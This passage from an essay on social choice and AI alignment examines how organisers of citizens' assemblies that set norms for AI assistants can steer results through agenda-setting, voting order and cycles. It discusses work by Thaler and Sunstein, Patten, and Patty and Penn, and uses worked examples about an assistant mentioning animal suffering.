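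Unlike these voters, members of a citizens' assembly often don't know exactly what they want, because they haven't heard the evidence yet. *Choosing Choices* (Godefroy and Perez-Richet, 2012) studies committees whose members first vote on whether to admit an issue, then learn more about their own preferences, and finally vote on a proposal. The U.S. Supreme Court works roughly this way, since four of its nine justices can admit a case but a majority decides it.

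Godefroy and Perez-Richet found that members vote to admit an issue less often when the admission rule is stricter, at least if holding the second vote is little burden. A member's vote on admission matters only if it is the deciding one, and under a strict rule this means that many others have voted to admit the issue. The proposal will therefore probably have strong support later, even if the member turns out to oppose it.

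To illustrate the effect, suppose a committee of five needs three votes to pass a proposal. Each member who votes to admit an issue has a 70 percent chance of supporting the eventual proposal, and each of the others has a 30 percent chance. The table shows what one member should expect when they cast the deciding vote on whether to admit the issue.

| Votes needed to admit | Chance of passing if the member supports the proposal | Chance of passing if the member opposes it |
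|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | 16% |
| 4 | 84% | 48% |

The proposal is more than three times as likely to pass if the member ends up supporting it as if they end up opposing it under the lenient rule, but less than twice as likely under the strict one. A member who would gain as much from a good proposal as they would lose from a bad one should vote to admit the issue when their chance of ending up in favour is above 23 percent under the lenient rule, or 36 percent under the strict one. A strict rule therefore hinders an unfamiliar topic such as animals in two ways, because the topic needs more votes and each member is less willing to give one.

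A stricter rule for the final vote makes members more willing to admit an issue, because a proposal they come to dislike is less likely to pass. An organiser worried about surprising results could therefore make topics easy to admit and recommendations harder to pass, although the stricter final vote would favour the developer's default.

Godefroy and Perez-Richet also compare these rules with giving one member control over admission. When the second vote is only a small burden, this agenda setter admits issues less often than a committee in which one vote is enough, but more often than one that requires unanimity. Compared with a planner who knew everything the members knew and wanted the best average result for them, members can be too willing to admit issues when one vote is enough and too reluctant under unanimity. But the planner counts only the members' own gains and losses, so a rule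 that admits the right number of issues by this standard could still admit too few that matter to animals or future people.

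## If no agenda is neutral, what separates legitimate agenda-setting from steering?

Any rule an assembly uses to admit topics makes some results more likely than another rule would. An organiser accused of rigging the agenda could reply that any agenda would have influenced the members, so they have no grounds to object to this one. Philosophers and economists have argued over the same defence for nearly two decades, mostly using the example of a school cafeteria.

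### Does unavoidable influence excuse the person who chose it?

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Nudge* (2008) that whoever arranges a choice affects what people choose. In their example, Carolyn runs food services for a school system. Students tend to pick the food they notice most, so every layout favours some dishes. Carolyn could arrange the food to raise profits, to improve students' diets, or at random, but she has to arrange it somehow. Thaler and Sunstein concluded that she should choose the layout that makes students better off. Sunstein (2024) still maintains that "some form of choice architecture is inevitable", meaning some design of the setting in which people choose.

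*In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* reports that critics accept that settings always influence people, but deny that this gives anyone a reason to influence people on purpose. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch argued in 2010 that people exercise power over others when they design a layout to change behaviour, but not when the layout is unplanned. On this view, Carolyn can avoid choosing a layout for its effect, even though any layout will have one.

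Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, defend a narrower version of Thaler and Sunstein's argument that depends on what the designer knows. If Carolyn can predict the effects of every available layout, including the existing one, she chooses its effects even by leaving it alone. Suppose protesters get her sacked, and untrained staff happen to set up almost the same layout. James, her equally expert successor, sees what it will do and leaves it in place. A customer has no better complaint against Carolyn than against James. But if a novice manager can predict the effects of only one layout and uses it to influence people, the customer can fairly object, because the novice could have avoided doing so.

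In the flying club, likewise, a secretary who wrote Levine and Plott's questions by accident would not have controlled the result in this sense. A secretary who found the questions in a file, worked out which fleet they would produce, and used them anyway would be in the same position as James. Most organisers of assemblies know too little about their members to predict what each agenda would produce, but a company that has surveyed its users first may know enough. If it expects an assembly to adopt a rule on animals and leaves animals off the agenda, it can't defend the omission by saying that it merely left things as they were.

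Ivanković and Moles stress that their argument doesn't favour any particular direction. It shows only that a layout deserves no credit for being unplanned, and people can still object to what a layout promotes. So "somebody had to choose an agenda" is a good answer to members who object to any influence at all, but not to those who object that the agenda served a sponsor.

An agenda also differs from a cafeteria layout in ways that weaken the excuse. Nudges, as Thaler and Sunstein define them, leave all options available and are easy to resist. Carolyn would no longer be nudging if she moved the desserts so far away that students had to make a real effort to get them. The emphasis of a briefing paper resembles a cafeteria layout, but leaving animals off an agenda is more like taking a dish off the menu.

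An assembly needs an agenda, but it doesn't need one person to control it. *The Power to Nudge* (Schmidt 2017) sets out the objection that nudging increases a government's uncontrolled power over citizens, or "alien control". This objection is weaker when the people being influenced can change or stop the influence.

Organisers could also avoid choosing by drawing lots. Ivanković and Moles doubt that this would help much in a cafeteria, because a random layout might be harmful. It might, for example, give the best spot to iron-enriched food, which is dangerous for people with a rare metabolic condition. If the manager removes the harmful layouts first, she is designing again. Voting orders are easier to randomise. In the three-member assembly that must choose between silence about animals (N), a limited rule (L) and always weighing their interests (F), drawing one of the three orders by lot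 gives each option a one-in-three chance of winning if members vote sincerely. Drawing topics by lot has the same problem as the cafeteria, because most possible topics are useless and whoever screens the list first is setting the agenda.

### Neutral aims and neutral effects

Political philosophers face a similar problem when they ask whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ways of life. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, John Rawls (1988) distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. A state is neutral in aim if it doesn't set out to favour any way of life, and neutral in effect if its policies don't help some ways of life more than others. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible in practice, since any set of institutions will help some ways of life gain followers.

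Outcome-neutrality is a demanding kind of neutrality of effect. Judging organisers by their aims can give the wrong answer, though it seems a natural alternative if no agenda can be outcome-neutral. Patten gives an example in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012). Suppose legislators make the majority's religion official because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority, not because they think the religion is true. Their aim has nothing to do with the merits of any religion, yet most people would say the state had taken sides.

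An organiser who leaves animals off the agenda to please a sponsor is in a similar position. He may have no opinion about animals and want only to keep the money. He arguably does aim to prevent a rule on animals, but only as a means, just as the legislators want an official religion only as a means. An organiser who adds animals because she thinks their interests matter is plainly not neutral in her aims. If we judged only by ultimate aims, the first organiser would look more neutral than the second.

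Patten proposes a third standard, neutrality of treatment, which requires a state to help or hinder rival ways of life equally, whatever the results. For an assembly, this could mean that a proposal about animals gets as much time and evidence as one about privacy, and needs as many votes to reach the agenda. The sponsor's organiser fails this standard even if he has no view about animals. Patten considers neutrality a weighty reason, but one that others can outweigh, and bases it on people's fair opportunity to live by their own convictions. The standard therefore protects members who care about animals more directly than it protects animals.

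Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, repeats the philosopher Michael Pendlebury's warning that neutral effects and neutral justifications are harder to separate than they seem. This is especially true of agendas because organisers can predict their effects. An organiser who knows that an agenda will prevent a rule on animals needs a reason to accept that effect, and members can ask whether the reason is a good one.

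### Reasons for choosing one defensible result

In *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014), the political scientists Patty and Penn start from cases where several results are defensible and no rule identifies the best one. In 1986 and 2004, the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether judges could strike down electoral maps drawn to disadvantage a political party. The justices and litigants proposed at least six standards of fairness, including that districts be compact and that a party with a majority of votes win a majority of seats. A map can meet one standard and fail another. In 2004, four of the nine justices concluded that courts had no workable way to decide such claims.

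Patty and Penn think most important political decisions are like this. Riker used the impossibility theorems to attack the idea that votes reveal a popular will. Patty and Penn instead conclude from them that a legitimate decision needs a justification as well as a vote. In *The Possible Dream*, a review of their book, the legal scholar Jennifer Nou says the justification must make each step consistent with a principle and with the steps before it, and must explain why some alternatives were left out.

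The example with four policies shows how such a requirement can rule out a result. Suppose the principle is majority preference, and a justification for a policy is a list that ends with it, in which each policy beats all the earlier ones. The list may omit a policy only if something on it beats that policy. The list *y*, *x* justifies *x*, because *x* beats *y*, and *y* beats the omitted policies, *w* and *z*. No list justifies *w*, the setter's favourite. Only *x* could come before *w*, because *w* beats nothing else, but then *z* would be omitted even though neither *x* nor *w* beats it. The setter could get sincere voters to adopt *w*, but could not justify it to them in this way. This fits the book's claim that such explanations can always be found, "though not for every possible choice".

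In the three-member assembly, however, every option passes. N is justified because it beats L, which beats the omitted F. The same reasoning around the cycle justifies L and F. A chair who had arranged the votes to get F could therefore justify the result as well as an honest chair could.

The account also depends on which principle the group adopts. The chapter *Principles and Legitimate Choice* sets aside how the principle came about, and *Social Choice and Legitimacy* offers no guidance on what it should be. An organiser could adopt the principle that no decision should cost a sponsor money, apply it consistently, and cite it to explain every omission from the agenda. Members would need a reason from outside the account to reject the principle.

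One such reason comes from the purpose of the assembly. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, observe that reasonable people disagree about values, so a developer can't simply prove that its norms for an AI system are correct. Supporters of democratic procedures hope to justify the norms politically instead, by giving the people they affect a say in them. A principle that protects sponsors gives those people no reason to accept the result. The same point counts against an organiser who secretly arranges the agenda to get a pro-animal norm because she is sure it is right, since she would have much less need for an assembly if she could prove that to everyone.

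### Two organisers and four tests

An example with two organisers, Ines and Omar, makes it easier to compare tests for steering. Each works with Kira, Leo and Mona, who want an assistant to mention animal suffering in 60, 10 and 0 percent of relevant conversations, respectively. The assistant currently never mentions it.

Ines puts animals on the agenda because she wants a pro-animal norm, and she tells the members so. They can propose any figure, and a majority can drop any topic. They keep animals on the agenda and choose 10 percent. Omar leaves animals out because a meat company is paying for the assembly, but he tells the members there wasn't enough time. A majority could add a topic, but nobody tries, so the figure stays at 0.

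| Test | Ines | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Did the organiser disclose the aim? | Yes | No |
| Could members change the agenda? | Yes | Yes, but he gave them a false reason not to |
| Would the organiser accept the same rule if it favoured the other side? | No | Yes |
| Does the result survive another reasonable agenda? | Yes if the order changes, no if the topic is left out | No if the topic is added |

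Omar fails the disclosure test because he lied about his reason. He could pass by announcing that the sponsor objected to the topic. That wouldn't make his reason a good one, but Kira and Leo would know what to object to. Levine and Plott's flying club never had that opportunity. Technical excuses can hide the real reason just as a claimed lack of time can. Bachmann and colleagues want important choices about public input settled democratically, partly so that technical arguments can't override that input.

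Disclosure helps only if people notice it. Ivanković and Moles imagine cafeteria posters that warn students how the layout affects them. One student, Jeff, reads the posters for several days but stops noticing them when exams take up his attention. Disclosing a conflict of interest on page 40 of a briefing pack might have as little effect.

Both organisers let members change the agenda, but this right was more useful to Ines's members, because anyone can see a listed topic and propose dropping it, while someone has to think of a missing topic before it can be added. If Omar had told the truth, Kira and Leo could have added animals by two votes to one, and the result would have been 10 percent. This gives organisers some reason to add neglected topics, as long as members can remove them. Steingrüber and Baum mention a comparable arrangement, in which the public identifies the relevant considerations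 and experts add any they think are missing. But members' power to change the agenda protects only what members care about. If all three had wanted a figure of 0, nobody would have added the topic, however much was at stake for animals.

Ines does worse when the sides are reversed. If the assistant already mentioned animal suffering in 30 percent of relevant conversations and a vote would lower that to 10, Ines admits she would leave the topic off the agenda. Her real rule is to raise the topic when doing so helps animals. Omar would leave out any topic a sponsor disliked, even if the sponsor sold meat substitutes and wanted to protect the 30 percent from a vote. He is consistent, but his rule lets anyone with enough money restrict the agenda. The test gives a different answer if Omar has to imagine being a member whose topic someone has paid to exclude, so the result depends on which people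 trade places.

Neither result passes the last test completely. Leo's 10 percent is the middle figure, so it wins whatever order the proposals come in, but only if the topic is on the agenda, and Omar's 0 depends on leaving the topic off. Whoever applies the test has to decide whether an agenda without animals is reasonable, which is what Ines and Omar disagree about. The test is also better at measuring how much an agenda mattered than at showing who behaved badly. An honest chair fails it when there is a majority cycle, because no proposal wins under every order of votes, and Omar would have passed it despite deceiving the members if all three had wanted 0.

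Disclosure and the power to change the agenda deserve the most weight, and they work best together. Ines's members knew what she wanted and chose to keep the topic when they could have dropped it. She was partisan, but it is hard to see what they could object to. Omar steered his members, because they could reasonably have objected if they had known his reason. Ines would also have steered her members if she had hidden her aim and offered only 20 or 60 percent. Leo and Mona would then have voted for 20 percent, although both prefer 10.

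### Sharing control of topics and proposals

Rules can limit an organiser's power before anyone has to judge the organiser's motives. If members choose the topics themselves, or specific questions within a broad field as in the two-step remit, the organiser has less power to keep an issue from reaching a vote. This solves part of the problem Barberà and Gerber identified, but members can still leave issues out for strategic reasons, and the commissioner still sets the field.

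Members who control the agenda may also disagree about which voting procedure to use. Dietrich (2005), in *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, proposes asking each member which procedure is right, working out which option each member's procedure would produce, and choosing the option that comes up most often. Suppose one member of the three-member assembly thinks the first vote should be between the two mildest options, N and L, in which case F wins. The other two think it should be between the two strongest, L and F, in which case N wins. Dietrich's rule selects N, by two members to one. But the rule depends on members naming the procedure they think is right. If they instead name whichever one produces their favourite result, each option gets one supporter and the cycle returns.

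Splitting the power to propose weakens McKelvey's chair and Romer and Rosenthal's setter, who both rely on being the only one who can make proposals. If members can add options, a chair can't defeat a popular compromise by leaving it off the list. But more proposals can also create a cycle, as they did for Hana, Ivan and Jo, and under the Borda count, adding an option with no chance of winning can still change the winner. An assembly could reduce these problems by using two-way comparisons and closing the list some time before the vote, though closing it early would exclude late ideas.

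### Making a cycle visible

An organiser can publish the result of every two-way vote, not just the votes used to choose the winner. This exposes a Condorcet cycle and the chair's influence over the result through the order of votes. In the three-member assembly, a chair who wants F schedules N against L and then N against F. The minutes show only two majority votes and F as the winner. If the chair must also publish the vote between L and F, everyone can see that a majority prefers L to F.

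| Vote | Winner | In the ordinary minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| N against L | N, 2–1 | Yes |
| N against F | F, 2–1 | Yes |
| L against F | L, 2–1 | No |

Voting on every pair of options takes three votes when there are three options and 45 when there are ten. Members can instead rank the options once and let a computer work out every comparison. Collecting complete answers also helps with connected yes-or-no questions. If an organiser asks Kira, Leo and Mona all three of their questions about animal suffering and publishes every answer, readers can see that the majority answers contradict each other.

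Publication can't reveal an option that nobody listed. If the chair removes F, the complete record is one vote in which N beats L, and it looks like a clear decision. Members may also rank options strategically if they know how the organiser will use the rankings.

A straw vote, like the one held before one of Plott and Levine's four agendas failed, gives members the same information before a binding decision. If the chair of the three-member assembly has already announced that N will meet L first, the first member can use that information to vote strategically, and L wins instead of F.

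But if the chair can set the order after the straw vote, the chair also learns from it and can put L against F first, so that F wins if members vote strategically. An organiser who offers a straw vote as a safeguard should therefore fix the order beforehand or draw it by lot afterwards. Even then, Eckel and Holt's experiments suggest that members without practice may not use what they learn from the straw vote.

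### Reopening a decision, or reporting that there isn't one

A right to reopen decisions weakens a chair who relies on a known deadline or on stopping the votes at the right moment. With such a right, the budget committee could have returned directly from (4, 3) to its starting policy.

When preferences form a cycle, however, the same right never produces a final answer, because some majority always wants to replace the current choice. Requiring a larger majority can end this. In an assembly of 99, with 33 members holding each of the three rankings, every option loses to another by 66 votes to 33. If reopening takes more than two-thirds of the votes, 66 isn't enough, so the first decision stands and the outcome depends on the original order of votes.

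The assembly could instead report that it has no stable majority. This treats the cycle as a finding about what members want, and avoids presenting F as their collective choice when most of them prefer L. Patty and Penn's account supports this, because an organiser who then recommends one of the three options has to explain why.

An AI system still has to act in the meantime, so the default applies unless the assembly has agreed on another fallback. This gives anyone who likes the default a reason to create a cycle. Suppose the system already follows the limited rule, L, and the list contains only N and L. N would win by two votes to one. The second member, who likes L best and N least, creates a cycle by adding F. The assembly then reports no stable majority, and L stays in force.

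Choosing among the three options by lottery wouldn't remove the incentive, since the second member prefers any chance of L or F to getting N for certain. But it would be wrong to ban adding F for that reason. F is the third member's favourite, and leaving it off the list would have made N look like a settled choice when a majority prefers F to N.
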